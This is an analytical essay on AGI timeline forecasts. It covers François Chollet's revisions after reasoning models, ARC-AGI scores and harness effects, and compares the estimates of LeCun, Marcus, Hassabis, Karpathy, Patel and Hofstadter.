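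Patel's objection was still current in April 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems researchers had yet to solve. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he nevertheless expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, having told Axios in December 2025 that it might be five to ten years away. So someone can accept everything Patel said and still hold a shorter estimate than Chollet's. People disagree about how long a known gap takes to close, and neither Patel's objection nor Chollet's reply includes an estimate of that.

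### The bet on program synthesis

Readers of Chollet's case against language models interpreted the new estimate differently. A commenter on *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post recommending his August 2024 keynote, pointed out that he had since acknowledged OpenAI's reasoning models as a significant breakthrough. A forum critic who admires the keynote accepts its arguments about language models but rejects the five-year estimate. The critic thinks it unlikely that program synthesis is the key to AGI, and also unlikely that researchers will solve everything else program synthesis requires within about five years.

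The critic adds that Yann LeCun, Jeff Hawkins and Richard Sutton also doubt that language models will lead to AGI. Each backs a different alternative and has at times suggested it might succeed fairly soon. At most one of these three and Chollet can be right about the key idea, unless the answer turns out to be a mixture. Nobody has an obvious theoretical reason to expect the right idea within a few years, though researchers clearly have a personal reason to hope for it. This is a good argument for distrusting any researcher's estimate of when his own approach will succeed.

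It applies less neatly to Chollet, because in August he based the date on what other companies' models had started to do, not on his own invention. The date also overlaps with the argument about language models, though the critic treats them as separate, because reasoning models are language models with further training. If they really adapt to new problems, part of the June 2024 case no longer applies to them. How large a part depends on what "program synthesis" covers. In December 2024 Chollet described o3 as searching through programs written in ordinary language. By that broad definition, the large labs have been doing program synthesis for some time, though the critic notes that none has confirmed it.

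Ndea, his own company, means something narrower. It wants to replace the fitted curve at the centre of deep learning with the shortest set of explicit rules that accounts for the data. For example, if each output in a table is three times the input plus one, a neural network fits a curve through the examples and goes wrong for inputs far outside them. The rule "multiply by three and add one" is right for every input, and two or three examples may be enough to find it. Ndea relies on the principle that the shortest description of the data is most likely to hold for new cases.

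Finding the rule is hard because swapping "multiply" for "add" in a program changes the answers abruptly, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Ndea is working on a substitute it calls symbolic descent.

Summify's summary of the Lightcone episode puts the chance that Ndea's approach will work at around 10 to 15%. This is weak evidence, since the summary is automated and misspells the company's name, so the figure may be wrong. It is also unclear what would count as success, or by when. But if the figure is roughly right, and Chollet thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030, he must expect a great deal from other people's approaches. Even if Ndea had a 15% chance and would certainly finish in time whenever it succeeded, all the other routes together would need about a 41% chance in the cases where Ndea fails. With a 10% chance for Ndea, they would need about 44%.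 As of 2026, those other routes are mostly further developments of the language models he used to call an off-ramp. The critic is therefore objecting to a bet that accounts for only a small part of the forecast.

Chollet's estimate still deserves a second look because by August 2025 he was a founder himself, and his timeline was shorter than the ones he had scolded other founders for in 2019. Five years is a convenient horizon for a research company, close enough to interest investors and recruits but far enough away that nobody expects a product next year. However, he attributed the revision to the success of his competitors' models, which does little to promote a company built on the claim that the field needs a different foundation. He also said on a start-up investor's podcast that his own approach would probably fail, so he was not overselling it.

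## The case that language models were on the path after all

The models that persuaded Chollet to shorten his estimate were language models with further training, and the most important one came from OpenAI, the company he had accused of delaying AGI. He had called language models an off-ramp from the path to AGI in June 2024, but fourteen months later his estimate depended on them. People who disagreed with him about this in 2024 could fairly claim they were right.

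### What the optimists got right

Patel's friends had expected developers to add deliberate reasoning to language models within a couple of years, by rewarding chains of steps that ended in correct answers. Chollet had called adding that reasoning the hard part. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later and announced o3 three months after that. As far as outsiders can tell, the company used roughly the method the friends had described.

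Three months is very little time to invent and train such a system, so OpenAI was almost certainly far along with it when Chollet called it hard. He couldn't have known this, because the labs had stopped publishing their best work, as he complained in the same conversation. But part of the idea had been public for years. Knoop told Patel that he had thought he knew what language models could do until January 2022, when a paper on "chain of thought" showed how much better they did when they wrote out their steps. The paper shocked him so much that he gave up running half of Zapier to do AI research.

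Patel also said that scores on older benchmarks had risen slowly for a while and then climbed quickly to the top. A model might solve a problem one time in a thousand, then one in a hundred, then one in ten, and developers could train it to do more of whatever had worked. He asked why progress on ARC should be different, and Chollet said that was an empirical question.

ARC scores also rose quickly. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-4o scored 5% in mid-2024 and the o3 preview reached 87.5% that December. On ARC-AGI-2, the best reasoning models scored about 3% in May 2025, and by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was above 90% on both versions, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. ARC-AGI-3 saw a similar rise in under six months. This pattern weakens Chollet's June 2024 argument more than any one score does. He had used near-zero results as evidence that language models lacked something fundamental,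 but those results were a poor predictor of how long the gap would last.

Alternatives to language models did much worse. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), tested a program search with no neural network, which solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter network trained only on ARC data, with no text. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% in ARC-AGI-2, so most of its ability did not carry over to harder puzzles in the same format. GPT-5.6 scored about the same on ARC-AGI-1 as on ARC-AGI-2.

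ARC Prize reports that one of the winners of the first milestone prize in the ARC-AGI-3 contest started from a template built around GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, even though entrants could have tried any approach.

The comparison is unfair, though. Case and Danger's program uses 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, costing $0.000035, and Cognizant trained and ran its network in a little over four hours on one chip. Chollet complained in 2024 that language models were taking the money and people that other ideas needed. His complaint isn't refuted by two researchers with a very small budget doing worse than OpenAI. Nobody can rerun the years since 2020 with the money spread more evenly, so this part of the off-ramp claim can't be tested.

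### Chollet's reply

Chollet answers that pre-training alone never worked on ARC. Despite its size, GPT-4.5 had scored zero on ARC-AGI-2, and so did Meta's Llama 4, according to The Decoder. The improvement came from models that do a lot of computation on a problem after they receive it, which he had said all along was missing.

Some of what he told Patel supports that account. Patel raised the AI researcher Trenton Bricken's idea that intelligence is just associative memory arranged in layers. Chollet called this "a matter of degree" rather than rejecting it outright, and said that a general system needs both memory and the ability to search to some depth. A reasoning model can be described in those terms, as a language model's memory with deeper search added. On this reading, o3 confirmed his theory of intelligence and refuted only his opinion about how hard it would be to add the search.

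The reply depends on treating reasoning models as different in kind from language models. Chollet did so on the day of the o3 announcement, writing in a passage Willison quotes that o3's ability to adapt was "never seen before in the GPT-family models". But a reasoning model is still a language model with further training, and its weights also stay fixed while it works.

Chollet's own usage in June 2024 weakens his distinction between o3 and language models. He told Patel that Jack Cole led "a branch of LLM approaches" that was doing well on ARC, and that Cole was "adding active inference to LLMs". Cole's system retrained itself on every puzzle, which is a bigger departure from an ordinary language model than anything o3 is known to do. If Cole's system was a language-model approach, so was o3. The distinction has since disappeared from OpenAI's product names too, as its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6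 models reason before they reply.

Chollet said that a model which answers at once, with nothing changing as it works, could not adapt to a new problem, and the ARC scores of plain models support this. But he also said that the fitted curve itself was the limit, and that broader generalisation would require "a different type of model". Reasoning models use the same type of curve, and get further by running it many thousands of times on a single problem and feeding each result back in. He could say that this loop is a new architecture, but a developer deciding what to build next would have done better to listen to Patel's friends. They had never claimed that scaling alone was enough, so the poor scores of plain models do not count against them.

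### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is the version of the benchmark made of small games without instructions. In its paper on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize reported that the best score at release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

ARC Prize scores strictly, dividing the number of actions people take on each level by the number the system takes and squaring the result. In an example from eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, a person needs 10 steps and an AI needs 100, so the AI scores 1%. An AI that took 20 would score 25%. An AI gets no extra credit for using fewer actions than people. A model could therefore score around 63% either by finishing every level with about a quarter more actions than people, or by matching people on about 63% of equally weighted levels and failing the others.

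| Model | Standard harness | Other harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% (harness maker's claim) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows a model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers between them. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately basic and treats every company's model alike. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see a record of its moves and some brief notes, but once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest of these too.

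Suppose a model works out on its tenth move that stepping on a blue tile opens a door. If its private reasoning is discarded after each move, it has to work this out again on the eleventh unless it wrote it in its notes. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the conversation when it grew too long, instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

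ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day OpenAI's next model launched in September 2026, reports its results with both approaches. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, which uses the two features OpenAI had recommended. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

The press often compares Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which admits to having made the same comparison, points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement and one the harness cannot explain. On the public games, Sol was also run with the same two settings as Astra and scored only 38.3%.

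Chollet had already made an argument against results like the 99.9%. When critics said in March that the rules of ARC-AGI-3 were built to produce low scores, he replied that models do well only with elaborate scaffolding built by people, such as special prompts and custom harnesses. In his view, the human intelligence is in the scaffolding, and a real AGI would not need it (eWeek reports both sides). This is a good objection to a harness that contains hints about the games. It is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, which contains nothing about the games and only lets the model remember its earlier thinking, as people who took the test were allowed to do. Besides comparing companies fairly, ARC Prize has another reason to keep the standard harness. Deciding what is worth writing down is a skill, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness.

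A perfect score doesn't seem to depend on OpenAI's software either. Strands Agents claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score to 99.95%, from 30.16% on the standard one. TNW reports that the same model cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built.

Astra's score of 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", reported by ARC Prize, is hard to reconcile with Chollet's explanation of progress. If plain language models had lacked long private deliberation, turning it off should have lowered the score more. The model could still learn from the growing record of its own moves, which is a kind of adaptation, and ARC Prize doesn't explain how the setting works. But the result suggests that much of what Astra needed was already in its weights when it started to play.

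### What Chollet and ARC Prize made of it

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the model that was AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test.

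ARC Prize called Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. It explained that the games are small, their rules never vary and each has a fixed goal, whereas the real world is open-ended. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

In the same post, ARC Prize admits it was wrong about efficiency. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, it had expected that an AI that solved a game would still need many more actions than a person. On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now thinks the leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people do.

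Efficiency at learning is the core of Chollet's definition of intelligence, so this result ought to matter most to him, but it covers only part of the definition. His 2019 formula counts both practice and prior knowledge against a system. The number of actions measures the practice, but nobody has measured how much of each game's solution Astra brought with it from training. Companies could also have trained on large numbers of similar games, a possibility Chollet raised in a 2026 interview with Fast Company Middle East, before any model had done well. He said that solving ARC-AGI-3 "the right way", without brute force or training on millions of games, would take the ingredients of human intelligence on a very small scale. He listed a model of cause and effect, and continual learning, in which a player learns one idea on the first level, then reuses it on the second and adds another.

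By that standard, either Astra has those ingredients in miniature or OpenAI found a way round the test. ARC Prize's description of Astra's play supports the first explanation. The model kept notes in a compact algebra it had made up for each game, recording the position of objects, what each control did and the order of the moves to come. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards. It then added a program for combat and another that tracked the patrols, and checked its predictions against the screen. For years Chollet had recommended something very close to this, a system that builds a small program to explain a new situation, but he thought this kind of model would not do it.

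Chollet seems to have been impressed. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and that he brought his AGI forecast forward again. As a rough illustration, not his own figure, if about four years remained before his 2030 date and the field covered them at double speed, AGI would arrive in late 2028.

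His view of language models in late 2026 is therefore very different from his earlier description of them as an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He still holds that pre-training alone does not produce general intelligence and discounts scores that companies get by training on a test's own format. But each time he has shortened his forecast, it was because of something a descendant of GPT-3 could do.

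### Grading the June 2024 commitments

Chollet made an unusual number of checkable statements to Patel. The grades below are as of October 2026.

| What he said in June 2024 | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| He would change his mind about language models if he saw enough cases of one adapting to a truly new task | Met | He said in December 2024 that o3 could do this, and in August 2025 gave it as his reason for a shorter estimate |
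| A language model was unlikely to reach 80% on ARC within a year | Failed | The o3 preview scored 87.5% after six months, though at great expense; the version the public could use scored 53% |
| A model that reached 80% without training aimed at the hidden puzzles would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI | Partly met | The score arrived, but OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 public ARC puzzles and has not said what else it used |
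| Models that also learn from images would not do much better just for that reason | Met | GPT-4o, which did, scored 5% |
| Scaling up pre-training would add skill but not the ability to handle new problems | Met, so far | GPT-4.5 scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 and zero on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Adding deliberate reasoning was the "very hard and unobvious part" | Failed | OpenAI released a model that did it within three months |
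| Going beyond local generalisation required a different type of model from a fitted curve | Mostly failed | Reasoning models run the same type of curve in a long loop |
| The best ARC systems would merge deep learning with program search, with the search in charge | Partly met | The best systems did search, but a language model ran the search |
| A system that solved ARC honestly would be a huge milestone but probably not AGI | Met | Hardly anyone now claims that the o3 preview was AGI |
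| There would be more software engineers in five years | Not yet due | June 2029 |
| OpenAI had set back AGI by five to ten years | Cannot be graded | Nobody knows what would have happened otherwise |

Chollet grades well on what existing models could not do and poorly on how soon that would change. This is common among people who understand a technology's weaknesses well. Patel's friends had a better idea of what was coming, though they were vague about why the models of 2024 failed at simple puzzles, and Patel found some of their explanations contrived.

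Chollet based his prediction about software engineers on the claim that language models could not handle unfamiliar problems. He has since accepted that reasoning models can, so even if the prediction comes true in 2029, it will no longer support his original argument.

In the same interview, Knoop predicted that ARC would take years to solve. His prediction held for at least the first year of the contest, which had tight limits on computing, but not for the o3 preview.

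### Whether the goalposts moved

In March 2026, a poster on the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that over the next few years language models would master ARC-AGI-3, Chollet would say the companies had gamed it, and he would release ARC-AGI-4. In a bad case, the poster said, this would continue for 25 years. Another poster replied that Chollet had never pretended otherwise, since the plan was to keep making tests until one of them measured reasoning properly.

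The charge is unfair if it means he once promised to recognise AGI when a machine solved ARC. He told Patel the opposite six months before o3, and ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI. By September 2026, he also had not reacted as the forum predicted. ARC Prize credited Astra with real progress and did not accuse OpenAI of gaming the test.

But Chollet did change one standard. In 2020 he expected machines that matched people on ARC to be close to human level in fluid intelligence. The o3 preview scored well above the average person on the original puzzles, yet in 2025 ARC Prize credited such systems with only a little fluid intelligence, inefficiently used. Efficiency had been central to Chollet's definition of intelligence since 2019, but his 2020 prediction set no condition about cost, and by its terms he should have been more impressed than he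 was.

Chollet's own answer is the test he proposed in December 2024, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize describes its benchmark series as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. On this view a new version doesn't move the goal, because the goal was always to reach the point where no new version could be made. The answer is coherent, and it has the advantage of being testable. If ARC Prize tried to make ARC-AGI-5 and could find no suitable tasks, Chollet would have to accept that AGI had arrived.

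How long each ARC-AGI benchmark lasts is also a rough measure of progress, and that time is shrinking quickly. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before a machine matched people on it. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about one year, since Chollet regarded it as saturated by March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months on the more generous harness.

Much depends on the phrase "easy for ordinary people", so it matters whether he has been consistent about it. He was already calling the puzzles easy in June 2024, when language models were scoring in single digits. He told Patel then that all of them were "very easy for humans", children included. The evidence offered for this has changed, from an average score on ARC-AGI-1 to at least two solvers for each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, based on tests with about 500 members of the public.

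That last figure means that people have solved every game, not that a typical person solves them all. Using ARC Prize's records of play, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the same scoring rules as the models. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the estimate is plausible, because a tester who gives up on a level presumably scores nothing for it and a slow one scores little. The "human baseline" that Astra beat was the median of the people who finished each level, which is a higher bar than the average of everyone who played. If machines had been compared with average people, they would have drawn level on all three tests sooner than ARC Prize's slogans suggested.

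The next version, ARC-AGI-4, will be harder to reconcile with Chollet's criterion. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to test "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Most people never improve an AI system and rarely invent anything, so ordinary people could easily fail such a test too. A low score would then show only that a machine couldn't match exceptional humans. A test of innovation could still meet the criterion. Chollet's favourite example of intelligence in 2024 was his three-year-old making up new Lego cars, which is open-ended innovation at a level nearly everyone can manage. If ARC-AGI-4 consists of tasks like that and people do well on them, the goal will be where he put it in December 2024. If it needs a talented engineer, the forum poster will have a point.

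## How other sceptics revised their estimates, or did not

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, who shared many of Chollet's objections to language models, still said that AGI was not close after seeing the same results from reasoning models. Andrej Karpathy and Dwarkesh Patel cared less about puzzles than about whether a model could do a job. Douglas Hofstadter had given up his scepticism in 2023, before reasoning models existed.

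Few other sceptics named a date early enough to revise it. In 2018 the writer Martin Ford asked 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs for the year by which human-level AI had an even chance of existing. Only two would guess on the record (Ford, 2018, *Architects of Intelligence*). The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200. LeCun, Marcus and Demis Hassabis were also among the 23, but any guesses they made are anonymous.

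### LeCun's minimum waits

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's top prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start his own company. He rarely says when he expects human-level AI, and usually gives only the minimum time he thinks it will take.

In December 2023, Yann LeCun explained on LinkedIn that by "not any time soon" he meant "clearly not in the next 5 years", according to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023). By March 2024 he had raised the minimum, telling Lex Fridman that it would take "at least a decade and probably much more", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* reports that he was still saying at least a decade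 that October. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

Taken literally, these statements rule out human-level AI before December 2028, March 2034 and April 2031 respectively. The earliest date he allowed for seems to have moved three years closer between 2024 and 2026, but his forecast may not have changed, since someone who had expected human-level AI in 2040 all along could have made all of these statements.

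Soon after OpenAI announced o3, LeCun made a remark that fits badly with his others. He told a panel at Johns Hopkins University that AGI was not centuries or even decades away, though still several years off, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*. A year earlier he had said it would take "probably much more" than a decade. Some people who expect AGI soon have cited the remark as a concession. But The Decoder was paraphrasing him, and even if o3 had shortened his estimate, he still doubted language models. In the same talk he said they were hitting a wall because companies were running out of text to train them on.

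LeCun has been much firmer about the method. In February 2025 he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), and Fortune (2025) reported that most academics in the field seemed to agree. Chollet would agree too. In December 2025 LeCun went further. The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) quotes him saying that a longer recipe was "just never going to work" either. In that recipe, companies also train on synthetic data, hire thousands of people to correct the model and "invent new tweaks on RL" (reinforcement learning, the training that produces reasoning models).

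Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that in February 2026 LeCun called language models a dead end on the path to AGI. In September, after GPT-6 Astra had all but completed ARC-AGI-3 on the more generous harness, the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He was less categorical at a conference in June, where, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he allowed that building better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". The two views imply different forecasts, because a slow path would still lead to AGI eventually.

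LeCun's minimum is long because he thinks several things have to work first. He told Fridman that a system must learn from video how the world behaves, have a large memory, reason, and plan at several levels of detail. These abilities must then work together, and he expected further problems that researchers had not yet met. Chollet had considered adaptation to new problems the slowest requirement, so o3 mattered a great deal to him, but it added nothing to the one LeCun considers slowest, learning how the physical world works.

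He supports this by estimating that a child takes in roughly as much data through the eyes in the first four years as all the public text on the internet contains, about 10¹⁴ bytes. A child is awake for some 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, in those years, so the rate is about 1.7 million bytes a second. A four-year-old who has seen that much knows how objects fall, spill and break, but a model that has read as many bytes cannot run a robot that does what a cat can do.

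LeCun's comparison shows that text is a small share of the data a machine could learn from, but not that a machine needs the rest. One second of video is nearly identical to the next, so a byte of video may carry much less information than a byte of text. Children who are blind from birth also grow up intelligent without any of this visual data.

### Marcus, who agrees with one Hassabis and not the other

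Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades and wants to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. His forecast has hardly changed since 2022. That May, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI did not exist by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. He named five things that AI would be unable to do by then:

- watch a film and explain what is going on in it
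- read a novel and answer questions about the characters and plot
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Marcus offered Musk a bet based on a list of tasks. Marcus would lose if AI managed three of them. Musk didn't take the bet. In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI could do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The second list kept most of the first and added harder tasks, including a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize and a book worthy of a Pulitzer.

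In mid-2026 Marcus restated the forecast in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, writing that "we won't see AGI this decade" and that nobody was even close (Marcus, 2026). The forecast now covers about three and a half years instead of more than seven, which makes it easier to defend, but it is also bolder because models can do many things they could not do in 2022.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for predicting the structure of proteins, is a useful contrast to Chollet. He was never the same kind of sceptic, since he has long expected AGI within his own career and his company builds large language models. But he has also held that today's models need new ideas. At Davos in January 2026 he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, "and I mean all". It would have to produce a theory like general relativity, not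 just solve a hard equation, and invent a style of art, as Picasso did. It would also need physical skill. He said such a system was five to ten years away, which means 2031 to 2036.

About four months later, at Stanford, Hassabis put AGI at "2030 plus or minus a year". NDTV reports that he had just told Axios it would arrive in 2029 or 2030. Going by the middle of each range, his estimate became three or four years earlier in four months, as large a change as Chollet made in fourteen months.

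Marcus treats this as a contradiction, and says he is "100% with" the Hassabis of January. The change may be smaller than Marcus suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis also said at Davos that there was a 50% chance of AGI "within the decade". His estimate barely changed if he meant by 2030, but it changed a lot if he meant within the next ten years. As a reason for the shorter date, he told Axios that "we can see agents really happening now". Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Their progress is a good reason to expect more automation soon, but it has little to do with whether a machine can invent general relativity.

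Marcus, one of the field's most combative sceptics, agreed with the January range. If he accepts all of it, he expects AGI between 2031 and 2036, which overlaps with Chollet's March 2026 answer of 2030 or the early 2030s. More likely, he was endorsing Hassabis's reasons for thinking AGI is a long way off, and would not accept 2036 as a deadline. Even so, the range would have seemed optimistic in 2019.

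Marcus's own tests are also less demanding than Hassabis's definition of AGI, which he now accepts. None of the tasks on the 2022 list requires genius. An AI could explain films, answer questions about novels and write long programs without being able to come up with anything like general relativity, and Marcus would then lose that bet but still be right by Hassabis's definition. The 2024 bet is closer to that definition. Three of its ten tasks require exceptional creativity (writing a prize-winning book, writing a prize-winning screenplay and making a great discovery), and an AI must complete at least one of them to reach eight.

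### Karpathy, Patel and learning on the job

Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later ran the AI team at Tesla, estimated in October 2025 that AGI was about ten years away. This is a single estimate, not a revision of an earlier one. He gave it in an interview with Patel, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy was talking about agents that a manager could treat like an employee or an intern. He said these did not work yet because they lacked intelligence, could not use a computer properly and had no continual learning. "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it," he said, and it would take about a decade to fix all of this.

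Karpathy drew his evidence from writing nanochat, a compact program for building a small chatbot from scratch, for which he had found coding agents unhelpful. They did well on standard code that is common on the internet, but they kept misreading his unusually arranged code because they remembered how other people usually did things. Chollet had made the same point with the Caesar cipher to support a conclusion about intelligence, whereas Karpathy used it to judge when he could delegate his work.

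Karpathy's ten-year estimate depended partly on the tools available when he made it. Agents that could write nanochat would remove that part of his case within days, but would not change LeCun's list. The rest of Karpathy's case is continual learning, which does not improve just because an agent gets better at code. He did not consider ten years pessimistic. In a follow-up post, he wrote that it would normally seem very bullish and looked slow only next to the hype.

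Patel had given models' inability to learn on the job as his own reason for caution a few months before he raised it with Chollet. In his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending about a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for producing his podcast. They did each small task moderately well, but he could not coach them as he would a person. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, and even odds that by 2032 one could learn on the job as quickly as a person in any office work.

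Patel's estimate of when AGI will arrive had hardly changed. In *Will scaling work?*, from December 2023, he gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce AGI by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, that implies an even chance by the end of 2033, slightly later than the 2032 he gave in the essay. The essay can look like a retreat because he had put the case for scaling to Chollet in their June 2024 interview, but the change was in how much he thought the models were worth in the meantime.

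Karpathy's and Patel's definitions describe a good office worker, so they leave out abilities that LeCun and Hassabis insist on, such as loading a dishwasher or inventing cubism. Yet Karpathy's date, about 2035, is later than the one Hassabis gave in May for a much more demanding system.

### Hofstadter's change of mind in 2023

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter drew many people into AI research with his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In it he guessed that a program would need general intelligence to beat every human at chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Hofstadter was still sceptical of AI in June 2022, when he published examples in The Economist of GPT-3 confidently answering nonsensical questions and concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about.

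A year later, he said in a video interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought computers could in principle match human intelligence, but so far in the future that he need not worry about it. Now he thought computers might soon leave people behind. Part of him said this would take five years, part said twenty, and part had no idea.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed Douglas Hofstadter's mind by doing something he thought their design ruled out. He had believed that thinking needed loops, but signals in these networks run only from input to output. He is the only one of these sceptics who openly gave up an argument about architecture. He had not said beforehand what would change his mind, unless his chess prediction counts, and its failure 26 years earlier had not changed it.

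Hofstadter was persuaded by plain language models, a kind of system that Chollet still described as having close to zero intelligence more than a year later. LeCun offered a possible explanation at Brown, saying that such systems "fool us into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language". Later evidence supports Chollet and LeCun on this point, since GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1 a year after Hofstadter's interview. But Hofstadter may have reached a reasonable forecast from weak evidence. His range of five to twenty years, or 2028 to 2043, looks better in late 2026 than LeCun's "probably much more" than a decade.

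### The estimates side by side

| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | What counts as AGI | Main evidence | Test named beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Mid-2024: about 10 years (recalled in 2025) | August 2025: about 5 years | Learning any new task as efficiently as a person | Reasoning models adapting to new puzzles | Yes: adaptation to truly new tasks |
| LeCun | March 2024: at least 10 years, probably much more | April 2026: more than 5 years | All human abilities, including physical ones | Models do not learn how the physical world works | No score or date; he points to cats and household robots |
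| Marcus | May 2022: not by 2029 | Mid-2026: not this decade | All human cognitive abilities, up to genius, plus physical skill | Distance from that definition | Yes: five tasks in 2022, ten in 2024 |
| Karpathy | – | October 2025: about 10 years | An agent one could employ like an intern | Agents failing on his own code; no continual learning | No |
| Patel | December 2023: 70% by 2040 | June 2025: even odds by 2032 | Learning on the job in any office work | His own attempts to use models at work | Yes: business taxes by 2028 |
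| Hofstadter | Before 2023: too far off to worry about | Mid-2023: perhaps 5 years, perhaps 20 | A machine that matches the human mind | Fluency of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | No |
| Hassabis | January 2026: 5 to 10 years | May 2026: about 2030 | As for Marcus | Progress of agents | In outline: a theory like general relativity |

The earlier and later columns mix different kinds of estimate. Hassabis and Chollet give a central estimate, Marcus and LeCun give a date before which they say AGI will not arrive, and Patel gives a probability. Only Chollet, Hofstadter and Hassabis clearly shortened their timelines.

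Only Chollet revised his estimate because of a benchmark. He had designed the test and thought for years about what a good score would mean, which gave him an advantage. Benchmarks also produce a result on a particular day, so a person who has tied an opinion to one has to respond. Hassabis revised his estimate based on how useful AI systems were, and the same kind of evidence kept Karpathy and Patel cautious. Usefulness is closer to what most people want to know, but it is hard to measure, and each of them judged it by the tools and tasks he happened to have. An architectural argument like LeCun's can last much longer, because however high a system scores, he can always say that it did so without the part he thinks is missing.

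### Why reasoning models moved Chollet and not the others

LeCun and Chollet agree surprisingly closely about what a reasoning model does. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses systems in which a language model writes many candidate chains of steps and a second network rates them and picks the best. Chollet guessed in December 2024 that o3 worked in much this way, and in the post that Willison quotes, he called it "deep learning-guided program search". Both men think that search is essential to intelligence and that plain language models lack it. They also agree that a model with search is no longer a pure language model, and Willison wondered on the day o3 was announced whether it still counted as one.

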